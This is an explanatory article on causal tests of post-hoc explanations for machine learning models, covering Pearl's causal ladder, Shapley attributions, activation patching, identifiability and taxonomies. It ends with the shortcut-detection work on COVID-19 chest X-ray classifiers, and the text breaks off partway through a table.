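# Causal tests of post-hoc explanations for machine learning models, and how to choose one for a use case

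## What post-hoc explanations claim and what makes a test causal

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples well. A large neural network has billions of weights, with nothing to indicate what each one does. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and describes why the model behaves as it does, without changing how the model is built. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, 2020) contrasts such explanations with models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees.

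Post-hoc explanations commonly take five forms. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output. LIME and SHAP do this for many kinds of data, and a saliency map does it for the pixels of an image. A counterfactual example is an altered input that gets a different output, such as the same loan application with a higher income. A concept explanation links the output to something a person would name, such as stripes in a photograph or politeness in a letter. A circuit is a set of network components and the connections between them that supposedly carries out one behaviour. The fifth form is a reason that a language model states in words for its own answer.

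Most post-hoc explanations include a causal claim, even when the method behind them measured only a correlation. "The model refused the application because of the postcode" implies that a different postcode could have led to a different decision, which someone can check by changing the postcode. A causal test changes an input, a concept, an internal state, a weight or a stated reason, and compares the result with what the explanation predicts.

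Researchers often claim more than such tests have shown. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, annotated 186 claims from 50 papers about the inner workings of models and found that roughly half can be read as saying more than their evidence supports. They judged the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely, so the count reflects how claims are worded more than whether they are wrong.

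### The causal ladder

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, sorts causal questions into three levels, or rungs. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives each level its own notation.

The first rung is association, p(y | x), which is the probability of outcome y among cases where we observe x. The second is intervention, p(y | do(x)), which is the probability of y when someone sets x, regardless of what would normally determine it. The third is the counterfactual, y(x ← x′), which is the outcome a single past case would have had if x had taken another value x′.

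Evidence from one rung is generally not enough to answer questions from a higher one. Pearl's example is a shop that wants to know what would happen if it doubled a price. The shop cannot tell from old sales data, because earlier high prices may have occurred under different circumstances.

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it. It is identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions determine its value. If they do not, more data of the same kind will not help.

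### A toy classifier

Take a model with two inputs, x1 and x2. Each is +1 in half of all cases and −1 in the other half, and the two agree in 90% of cases. So both are +1 in 45% of cases, both are −1 in another 45%, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 5%. The true label is x1, and the model outputs x1. It ignores x2. (The example adapts one by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, where the two inputs always agree.)

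The output is +1 in 90% (0.45 / 0.50) of the cases where x2 = +1. If we set x2 to +1 in every case and leave x1 alone, the output still follows x1, so it is +1 only half the time. In a single case where both inputs are +1, flipping x1 changes the output to −1, but flipping x2 has no effect.

| Rung | Question | Answer in the toy classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Association | p(output = +1 \| x2 = +1) | 0.9 |
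| Intervention | p(output = +1 \| do(x2 = +1)) | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual | Output of the case (+1, +1) with x2 flipped | still +1 |
| Counterfactual | Output of the case (+1, +1) with x1 flipped | −1 |

Suppose an observer records only x2 and the output. A different model, one that copies x2 but makes a random error one time in ten, would produce the same record. Under do(x2 = +1), that model would output +1 in 90% of cases, while the real model would do so in 50%. The record therefore does not identify the effect of x2. An observer who also records x1 can tell the two models apart, because the inputs disagree in 10% of cases. In the version by Janzing and colleagues, the inputs never disagree, so only an intervention can distinguish a model that copies x1 from one that copies x2.

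The step from the second rung to the third is easier to miss. If the model instead outputs the product of x1 and x2, the first two numbers in the table are still 0.9 and 0.5. Setting x2 to −1 also gives 0.5, so x2 has no effect on average. Yet flipping x2 now flips the output in every case, and the average effect is zero only because the flips go both ways and cancel out. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, warn against inferring a claim about an individual from a population average in this way. A randomised experiment shows the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, but not which pairs of outcomes belong to the same person.

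Attribution methods differ in which rung they use. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For the case (+1, +1), the expected output starts at 0. With ordinary conditional probabilities, adding x2 first raises it to 0.8, and x1 then adds the remaining 0.2. In the other order, x1 raises it to 1 and x2 adds nothing. So x2 gets a credit of 0.4, even though the model never uses it. If do(.) replaces conditioning, x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 1.

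In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in health survey data. They trained a linear model without body mass index to predict death within five years, and the conditional version still gave body mass index credit.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one, but this is still disputed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts their position with the view of Aas, Jullum and Løland that such interventions test a model at points that don't occur in the data. In the toy classifier, do(x2 = +1) raises the share of cases with disagreeing inputs from 10% to 50%. That does no harm here, because the model copies x1 everywhere. But if a network has seen few such combinations, its output on them may be an accident of training. Still, a score that credits an unused input is the wrong score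 for finding out which inputs the model uses.

### Interventions inside a network

Every intervention replaces one value with another. The replacement is part of the question being tested, and a careless choice can make the result misleading. For example, the average of x1 over all cases is 0, a value that no case has. When x1 is set to 0, the toy classifier outputs 0, which is neither label.

In a neural network, most of the work happens between input and output, in layers of intermediate numbers, the activations. Experimenters can set these too. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, measure the importance of an internal state z by its indirect effect:

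IE = m(x | z = z1) − m(x | do(z = z2))

Here x is the input, m is a measure of the output (such as the probability of a certain answer), z1 is the value z takes in a normal run, and z2 is the replacement value. z2 is usually zero, the average of z over many inputs, or the value of z on another input.

Ablation removes the contribution of an input or an internal component by overwriting it with a replacement value, most simply zero. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another run and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

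1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations of one layer with the saved ones.
3. See how far the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" have moved.
4. Repeat for the other layers.

If patching the layer shifts the answer towards "Paris", the layer carries something that depends on the landmark. Ablating the layer would reveal less. Patching keeps whatever the two prompts share, but ablation may also remove the information that the text is in English and that the sentence is about a location, and losing any of this could make the answer wrong.

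The direction of the copy also matters. Copying a state from a run with the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a small logic gate to show that the two tests can disagree. If a component C needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If C needs only one of them, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A alone leaves the behaviour intact.

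### What full access to a network leaves open

Trained networks are unusually good subjects for experiments. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and set every number inside a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. Researchers can also repeat a run and change only one number, because the same weights and input give the same activations. By contrast, Pearl notes that doctors cannot go back and see how the patients who took a drug would have done without it.

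Language models usually draw each next word at random from the probabilities they compute, so a causal test must account for differences between runs that are due to chance. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, separate chance from the model's computation by adding a random number to the model's score for every word and picking the word with the highest total. With the random numbers held fixed, the model can produce only one text, so one can alter the model and see what that particular text would have become. Using this method, they found that edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated completions. The results depend on how the random draw is modeled, because two ways of drawing words can have the same probabilities under every intervention and still give different counterfactual texts.

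Joshi and colleagues are stricter and count activation patching in general as evidence on the second rung only. They argue that a counterfactual claim needs a model of what stays fixed while one thing changes. For a claim about one named activation in a run without randomness, there seems to be nothing more to specify, so rerunning the network with that activation changed answers the counterfactual question. Their objection is stronger for a claim such as "had the model not recognised the landmark", because no single number in the network is that recognition.

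Geiger and colleagues observe that a network's weights and activations already give us all the low-level causal facts about it, but that these facts don't give people any understanding. An explanation has to group these numbers into a few named variables, and experiments may not determine which grouping to use. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of a given kind. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced its outputs without error, and a single circuit could have several valid readings as logic gates. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by checking whether swapping internal states changed the output as each algorithm predicted. Both passed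 perfectly, each at several places in the network.

The other gap is between claims about the model and claims about the world. A model-level claim concerns how the output depends on the model's inputs or internal states, while a world-level claim concerns what would happen if a person or thing outside the model changed. Everything in the table above is model-level. Suppose x2 records whether a person exercises and x1 whether that person has normal blood pressure. If the 90% agreement arises because exercise affects blood pressure, getting everyone to exercise would raise the share of +1 outputs from 50% to 90%, even though the model ignores x2. If it arises because age affects both, getting everyone to exercise would leave the share at 50%. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so no experiment on the model can show which explanation is correct.

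Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, make the point with ice cream. Raise the sales figure in a model that predicts drownings from it, and the prediction goes up, though ice cream drowns nobody. They also prove that changing a model's inputs does pick out the direct causes in the world under certain conditions:

- the data include every relevant variable;
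- no input is an effect of the outcome;
- the model matches the conditional probabilities in the data exactly;
- the independences in the data are those of the true causal structure.

Few practical datasets are guaranteed to meet all four. Unmeasured causes can produce false positives, and if such a cause has no measured cause or effect among the inputs, the causal interpretation fails altogether.

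Which attribution is better can depend on the kind of claim being made. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. Conditional Shapley values, which spread credit over correlated inputs, recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional Shapley values. This is an advantage for a biologist choosing genes to test next, but the genes are still only candidates because the credit is based on correlation.

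### Why plausibility is no test

A reader who finds an explanation convincing has compared it with their own idea of how the task should be done, without checking it against the model. A doctor who thinks exercise is what matters would readily accept x2 as the toy classifier's reason, and nine cases in ten would seem to support the doctor's view. Conversely, an explanation that names an absurd shortcut can look wrong but be correct.

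*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers evidence that an explanation's plausibility is weak evidence that it is correct. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. The equivalent in machine learning is a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Randomising a network's weights can leave its saliency maps looking plausible. In the paper's own demonstration, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews with nontrivial accuracy, using the activations of a randomly initialised copy of BERT, a language model. This is probably because the words carry the sentiment, and random weights scramble the words without erasing them. A model's stated reasons are no more reliable,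 because many plausible reasons fit the same answer.

Studies with human users can show whether an explanation helps people, but a helpful explanation can still be false of the model. Intervening on the model does not rule out false explanations either, since some circuit searches and other causal methods have produced explanations for random networks. *The Dead Salmons* proposes running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and measuring how far the trained network's result exceeds the randomised copy's.

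## How the taxonomies sort causal tests

A causal test checks one claim, but most explanations make several. In the workshop paper *What's Your Use Case?*, Reber, Garbacea and Veitch (2023) propose a taxonomy of tests to address this problem. Post-hoc work on neural networks often aims for a mechanistic interpretation, a detailed causal description of how the model produces its behaviour. People who need an explanation may be unable or unwilling to write such a description, let alone evaluate one. Reber and colleagues therefore split the goal into smaller claims, each with its own method of evaluation. According to the paper's NeurIPS listing, they base the split on Pearl's ladder, the causal hierarchy.

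An illustration (not one of theirs) is the statement "layer 10 looks up the city where a landmark stands". It implies at least four things:

- someone can read the city off the activations of layer 10;
- changing those activations changes the answer;
- on this particular prompt, the model would not have answered "Rome" without layer 10;
- no other part of the network does the same job.

Someone who only wants to detect when the model represents the wrong city needs to establish the first claim. An engineer who plans to correct the city by changing the layer needs to establish the second. Neither needs the fourth, which is by far the hardest to test.

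Reber and colleagues also want to use the evaluations as learning objectives. If a test yields a score, a computer can search for explanations that score well, so nobody has to guess an explanation before testing it. But the search may find an explanation that passes the chosen test and fails the others, so the choice of test matters even more than it does in ordinary evaluation.

An earlier survey by Moraffah and colleagues divided causal work into counterfactual examples, model-based interpretability, causal models in fairness, and the use of interpretability to verify causal relationships. Those headings help readers find papers, but not choose the experiment a claim needs. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, came closer by asking what each explanation lets people change. He classified explanations as particular or general, and as mechanistic or social, which gives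 four kinds. A diagnostic explanation exposes the inner workings behind a particular output, and an explication makes a particular output understandable to a person. An expectation explanation gives stable generalisations about the model, and a role explanation justifies using the model in its social setting. Yao would judge each kind by how well it supports the intended change, so an explication that helps a patient understand a result does not fail merely because an engineer can't debug with it.

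### Three rungs and four targets

The most fully developed grid is in the 2026 position paper by Joshi and colleagues. They classify each question by which of the three rungs of the causal ladder it falls on and which part of the model it is about: inputs, activations, representations or weights. Representations are a layer's activations redescribed in other coordinates, in the hope that each coordinate (usually called a feature) stands for something a person can name.

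| Rung | Inputs | Activations | Representations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Which outputs are likely for this prompt? | (no separate question) | Which features are usually active for this prompt? Which outputs are likely when a feature is active? | (none) |
| Intervention | How does the output change if we change the prompt? | How does it change if we overwrite a layer? | How does it change if we strengthen or remove a feature? | How does it change if we edit the weights? |
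| Counterfactual | Would this run have ended differently with another prompt? | Would it have ended differently with other activations in this layer? | Would this behaviour still have occurred without this feature? | Would this input have produced another output if the weights had held different knowledge? |

The empty cell under weights makes sense because a trained model has only one set of weights, so there is nothing to correlate them with.

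Joshi and colleagues use one example, refusal, to explain the rungs of the ladder. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Let y be 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and let h be the model's representation at some layer.

On the first rung, researchers collect prompts, record h and test whether it predicts refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. If the probe predicts refusal accurately, refusal is decodable from this layer, but the layer may not compute refusal and the model may not use the information. Joshi and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which probes also learned randomly assigned labels, and others in which a probe's accuracy did not match how much the model relied on the property.

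On the second rung, researchers replace h with a chosen value h̃, let the rest of the network run, and compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the usual rate of refusal. A difference shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that h is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist under new jailbreaks.

The third rung concerns which change to h would have made the model refuse one prompt x₀ on which a jailbreak succeeded. The answer is a value h̃ for which y(h ← h̃), computed for x₀, equals 1. This answer holds for that one run. Extending it to other prompts takes further evidence, or a causal model that explains why the same change should work there.

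### Rung mismatch and the identification gap

A claim can go beyond its evidence in two ways. The first, which Joshi and colleagues call rung mismatch, occurs when the evidence comes from a lower rung than the claim needs. For example, a paper may conclude that a model "uses" a concept because a probe succeeded. Supporting that claim would require a different kind of experiment, in this case an intervention on the direction the probe found.

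An identification gap can remain even when the rung is right, which means the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Hypotheses that a given set of experiments cannot distinguish form an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up won't show which one it is, but using a magnet will.

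Autoencoders show the problem in mathematical form. An autoencoder consists of an encoder r, which turns an input x into features, and a decoder q, which reconstructs the input from them. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Now take any invertible transformation a, and replace the encoder with a⁻¹ ∘ r and the decoder with q ∘ a. The two changes cancel:

q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

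Both versions have exactly the same error but different features. If the first had one feature for speech and another for music, the second might have one for their sum and one for their difference. The training objective does not favour the version with nameable features.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a language model's activations into features, add a penalty that keeps most features at zero. This rules out many mixtures, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. Joshi and colleagues propose adding variation to the data. If a dataset contains some pairs of texts that differ in sentiment but not topic, and others that differ in topic but not sentiment, a suitable method can provably recover the two separately, up to their order and scale. There is no such guarantee if sentiment and topic always change together in the data.

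How precisely a project must identify features depends on its purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier can work with any mixing of features that keeps the two classes linearly separable. Steering, which means pushing activations in some direction to change behaviour, may only require finding the group of dimensions that a concept occupies. Editing a single fact requires identifying the individual features. These are proposals, and the paper lists the weakest sufficient requirement for steering and for editing as an open research question.

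Joshi and colleagues argue that identifiability matters even when a method seems to work, because methods that worked where researchers tested them have failed elsewhere: model edits reverted when someone paraphrased the question, steering was miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and probes broke when the data changed. They claim that identifiability lets people know in advance which assumption to check, but they concede that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts such failures before they happen.

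### Counting the mismatches

The pilot study behind their estimate that about half of claims can be read too strongly is informative mainly because it shows how hard the estimate was to obtain. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the 50 papers, copied out the claims and ranked each one twice, first by the highest rung the method could support and then by the rung the wording implied. "Correlates with" put a claim on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes", "represents" or "the circuit" on the third. The gap was the wording rank minus the method rank, with negative values set to zero.

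One claim had no valid score. Of the other 185, 86 had no gap, 76 were one rung too high and 23 were two rungs too high. So 53.5% had some gap (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Gaps were no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers, so lack of space probably doesn't explain them.

The interval reflects the choice of papers but not the disagreement between annotators, which was large. When seven language models classified the same claims from a fixed prompt, the share with a gap ranged from 34% (DeepSeek V3) to 66% (Mistral Large). The figure from Opus 4.5, one of the seven, fell to 42% under that prompt. All seven put the wording on the same rung for only about a third of the claims. Their overall agreement on the rung was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance. Humans wrote the rung definitions, reviewed the worked examples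 and oversaw a check of 43 claims against the original papers, but no human independently classified the full set.

A more basic difficulty is that the study classifies the word "encodes" inconsistently. Its codebook puts the word on the third rung, so a probing paper that uses it counts as overclaiming by two rungs. But the paper's closing checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim, which a probe would support. In one check, the researchers stopped counting 12 claims whose gap rested only on conventional wording, which lowered the share of claims with a gap to 47%, but they left the other 87 as they were.

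Strong wording is also little help in judging whether a result is true. One of the papers the researchers used for calibration described its findings as fully reverse-engineering an algorithm. Its methods alone did not support that description, but several groups have since replicated the findings. The pilot gives good reason to think inflated wording is common in this literature, but it doesn't establish a rate, and half is only one of several defensible figures.

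### Karimi's six questions

Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, sorts explanations by subject, with two questions for each:

- Data: What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate it?
- Model: How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work?
- Decision: Why did the model make this decision for this input? Why would the decision have differed if the input had been different?

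Karimi places questions about data ("Why are most successful applicants male?") on the first rung of the ladder, questions about the model on the second, and questions about a decision ("How can I change my loan rejection?") on the third.

Karimi's list ties each subject to one rung, but the grid of Joshi and colleagues does not. For example, "Would the model have refused this prompt if layer 12 had been different?" is a counterfactual about internal mechanisms, which has its own cell in the grid but falls between two of Karimi's groups. However, Karimi's list covers the world that produced the data, which the grid leaves out.

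Karimi argues more broadly that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the ground truth, which he takes to be a structural causal model. Such a model consists of the variables it explains, background factors it doesn't explain, an equation that gives each variable's value from its causes, and a probability distribution over the background factors. He offers one theorem that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely, and another that it is necessary, because any model that differs from it in a single equation, or in the distribution of the background factors, will give a wrong answer to at least one of them.

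The first theorem follows almost directly from Karimi's definition of an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true model. The second relies on an assumption very close to its conclusion, that for any two different causal models, at least one of the six questions has different answers.

The assumption can also fail. Let a hidden factor U be +1 or −1 with equal probability. In one model y = x · U, and in the other y = −x · U. The equations differ, but the two models produce the same data and the same results when someone sets x. They also imply the same counterfactuals about x and y, because flipping x flips y in both. The models differ only in which value of the hidden factor is labeled +1. The six questions can separate them only if "What underlying factors generate the data?" is read as a request for the hidden factor and its equation. The theorem then holds, but only because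 one of the questions is a direct request for the true model. Among models that fit the same observations, Karimi's proof discusses only those whose causal arrows point in different directions, and here the arrows are the same.

The theorem also concerns someone who needs all six answers, and a person with one question often needs much less. To find out whether the toy classifier from the previous section uses x2, it is enough to change x2 and look at the output, without knowing why x1 and x2 tend to agree in the world.

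Sufficiency also has a practical limit, because an answer can be accurate and complete by Karimi's definition and still be too complex for anyone to understand. He calls mechanistic interpretability an example of exact causal discovery, but observes that nobody can comprehend billions of low-level parts.

Karimi presents the theorems as an ideal that practitioners approximate but almost never have, like the best possible classifier in statistics. He accepts that this replaces one hard problem with another, and that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or anomalies. The theorems do not show that every explanation needs a complete causal model, but the recommendation to state which causal quantity an explanation is meant to approximate is still sensible.

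### Causes inside and outside the model

The distinction between model-level and world-level claims does not match the categories of either scheme, but it is the main division in the thesis *Causal Post-hoc Explainable AI*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The thesis defines internally causal methods as those that measure the direct effect of a model's input features on its output. Externally causal methods measure the indirect effect of real-world concepts, which affect the output only through the inputs. Observational methods, which make no causal comparison, form a third group.

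According to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025), an external explanation requires the model under study, a causal model of how the concepts affect one another, and a mapping that turns a set of concept values into an input, such as a photograph. To intervene on age, for example, an experimenter makes a person older in the causal model, which may also turn their hair grey. The mapping then produces a photograph of an older, grey-haired person, and the classifier labels it. A classifier that responds only to hair colour would show an effect of age in this experiment, but none if the experimenter altered the other signs of age in the photograph and left the hair alone. Both results are correct, because the first experiment measures the effect of age including any change it causes in hair colour, while the second measures only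 the effect of the other signs of age.

Each added part can be wrong, and an error in the causal model or the mapping will look like a fact about the classifier. Bjøru and colleagues therefore warn that people must interpret an explanation under the same assumptions used to generate it.

Their central measure is the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that introducing a concept would have produced a certain output, among cases that had neither the concept nor the output. This is a third-rung quantity, and even a perfect real-world experiment may not determine it. In the earlier example, x2 is exercise, x1 is normal blood pressure and the model outputs x1. Suppose a large randomised trial finds normal blood pressure in 90% of people who are made to exercise and in 10% of people who are kept from exercising.

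Of 100 people who don't exercise, 90 get the output −1. From the trial, we can tell only that between 89% and 100% of those 90 would have got +1 if they had exercised. If the ten with normal blood pressure would have kept it, then 80 of the 90 would have gained normal blood pressure, which is 89%. If exercise would have harmed all ten, then all 90 would have gained it. Bjøru and colleagues report an interval in such cases, when the causal model is only partly known.

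### Which counterfactuals a rerun can settle

Researchers can answer a counterfactual question about a network by rerunning it with one named activation changed, even though Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about language models "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. Pearl's method for counterfactual questions shows why the rerun works.

Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: inferring the background factors from what happened, setting the variable to its new value, and computing the outcome with the background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching carries out only the second step, because the other two require a structural causal model.

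In their example, a model that outputs "Paris" for "The Eiffel Tower is in" gets the layer 5 activations from "The Colosseum is in". The network itself is the causal model. Even a deterministic network has background factors to infer, which Karimi identifies as the properties of the particular input plus any randomness from outside. The experimenter has recorded the input and can fix the randomness, so the first step is already done. Patching the activations is the second step, and the rest of the network carries out the third by computing the output. If the patched run outputs "Rome", then the model would have output "Rome" had its layer 5 activations been those from the Colosseum prompt.

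The same goes for necessity in a single case. Joshi and colleagues express it as the condition that setting a component to zero changes the output for x₀. One rerun is enough to check this, but it doesn't show whether zero was a reasonable replacement value.

Their point about how researchers usually report such experiments is better supported. Most studies give the average change over a set of prompts, which is a second-rung result. The average can be zero even when the intervention flips every answer, as in the classifier that multiplies x1 by x2. If researchers reported the result for each prompt, they could make third-rung claims about those prompts without running a new experiment.

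Rerunning the model settles a counterfactual question when the question specifies exactly which input, activations or weights to change and what their new values should be. Many interesting questions are less specific. The answer to "Would the model have complied if the refusal feature had been absent?" depends on what counts as the refusal feature. Two autoencoders that reconstruct the activations equally well may divide them into different features, so removing "the refusal feature" would mean two different edits, possibly with different results. "Would it have answered differently if it had learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome?" has a similar problem, because many different weight changes would make the model give that location, and they may have different effects on its other answers. Rerunning the model also can't show what a rejected applicant's file would have contained if the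 applicant had taken a different job, because that depends on the world outside the model.

"Largely unverifiable" is therefore too strong for activations but about right for concepts. People mostly want explanations in terms of concepts, so a large problem remains.

### Where the variables come from

All these schemes assume that someone has already chosen the variables. Causal methods can estimate the effect of one variable on another, but they cannot supply the variables or confirm that they mean what their names suggest. Epidemiologists face this problem when they ask whether obesity causes death. The answer depends on how a person's weight would change, because diet, surgery and illness affect survival differently.

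There are many similar cases in language models. For example, the claim that a component "makes the model truthful" depends on how truthfulness is defined, and people disagree about whether it includes volunteering unwelcome facts or admitting uncertainty. Each definition gives a different variable, and the experiment may have a different result for each. Researchers still have to choose a definition when they study something as small and well defined as a single activation, because calling it "truthfulness" is a judgment.

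This is a serious objection to both 2026 frameworks, and Joshi and colleagues, like Karimi, partly accept it. Joshi and colleagues point out that a feature's label depends on the examples used for comparison. If the honest texts in a dataset are also the formal ones, a feature that tracks honesty looks the same as one that tracks formality. Karimi grants that there is no single correct way to divide a system into variables, and recommends concepts that suit the person who will use the explanation.

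Letting an algorithm find the variables still leaves people with choices to make. Unsupervised methods look for structure in data without human labels, and nonparametric statistics avoids assuming a particular formula, but somebody has to choose the data, the form of the input, and a criterion such as sparsity or statistical independence. People usually judge the criterion by checking cases where they already know the right answer. Joshi and colleagues likewise conclude that human judgment enters interpretability methods through the design of the method and the reading of its results. Causal representation learning, the field they draw on, still requires people to assume a family of possible causal graphs, though this is a weaker assumption than a specific graph.

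Researchers can let others inspect the choice, even if they can't avoid making it. They can define a variable in plain language, have a language model label texts by that definition, let people check a sample of the labels, and publish the procedure with the results. Anyone who disagrees can then go through a hundred examples and propose a better definition.

The choice of variable is subjective, but the results are not arbitrary, because an experiment can contradict the claim once the definition is fixed. Some definitions are also worse than others. Suppose researchers make letters more polite in two ways, by adding "please" and by softening the criticism. If a model's score rises with the first change and falls with the second, "politeness" is too coarse a variable to explain that model, and the researchers need to split it in two.

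## Checking the highlighted regions of a medical image

Suppose a hospital is considering a classifier that detects disease in chest X-rays. The classifier does well on test images, but it may do so by relying on a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the disease in the training data but has no medical connection to it. The shortcut could be a marker that one clinic puts on its images or an artefact of one scanner. The available explanation is a saliency map, a heat map that highlights the pixels with the highest importance scores. If the map is right, changing a highlighted region should change the classifier's output.

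### The COVID-19 X-ray study

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what they relied on (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021). Their first dataset combined images from two sources, as was usual. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from scientific papers, and the negative ones from 112,120 X-rays taken at a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In the second dataset, both the positive and negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain.

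Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did badly on the first. Such a drop suggests that a network uses a shortcut but doesn't show which one, and some shortcuts cause no drop. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, so a classifier that used sex as a clue could pass a test at a new hospital.

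To find the shortcuts, the researchers made heat maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It moves gradually from a reference image to the image being explained, adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way, and averages the result over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is left or right.

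The researchers then tested the markers directly:

1. Take one positive and one negative image and swap their markers.
2. Measure how far the classifier's log odds of COVID-19 move for each image.
3. Swap 1,000 random patches of the same size and compare.

With the new marker, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the predicted odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. None of the 1,000 random swaps lowered the positive image's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's log odds more. In another test, moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

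These counterfactual results for individual images show that the classifier responds strongly to a marker, but someone would have to repeat the swap over a whole test set to learn how often the marker determines the output. They are still much stronger evidence than the maps. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that a later classifier's maps highlighted wires, tubes and annotations, but could describe these only as possible signs of a shortcut.

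DeGrave and colleagues also generated counterfactual images with a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back again. Two further networks are trained to tell the generated images from real ones, which makes the results more realistic. A penalty for images that do not return to their original state after a round trip discourages needless changes. The generated images had altered lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also altered markers and borders. The classifiers reliably assigned these images to the new class.

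This method can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to look for. However, the CycleGAN learns how the two sets of images differ, and the classifier may use only some of those differences. With the toy classifier from the first section, a generator that turned typical negative cases into typical positive ones would flip both inputs, and the output would flip too, but not because of x2. To find out which change affected the output, one would have to undo them one at a time, for instance by pasting the original marker back into the generated X-ray.

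### Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

Swapping a marker tests one region that someone has picked out. Researchers who compare many explanation methods need a score for the whole map, and the oldest way to get one is a deletion test:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by their score in the map.
2. Overwrite the top 10% with a replacement value, such as the average colour.
3. Run the same model on the altered image and record the output.
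4. Repeat with larger shares and plot the results as a curve.

In a deletion test, the curve falls quickly if the map ranks the pixels well. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a good map makes the curve rise quickly. Deletion roughly tests whether the highlighted pixels are necessary, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient.

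In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found a serious problem with deletion. When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen such images. A steep deletion curve may therefore reflect the network's unfamiliarity with damaged images more than the quality of the map.

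Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), overwrites the top-ranked pixels in both the training and the test images, trains a new network, and measures its accuracy. An explanation method scores better when accuracy falls further. They trained five networks for each condition and compared 18 versions of the explanation methods with random deletion. Three common methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random deletion. Two others, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Both combine the maps computed for 15 noisy copies of an image.

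But retraining changes the question, as the toy classifier shows. Suppose we overwrite one input with random signs, and the true label is still the original x1:

| Overwritten input | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy of a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
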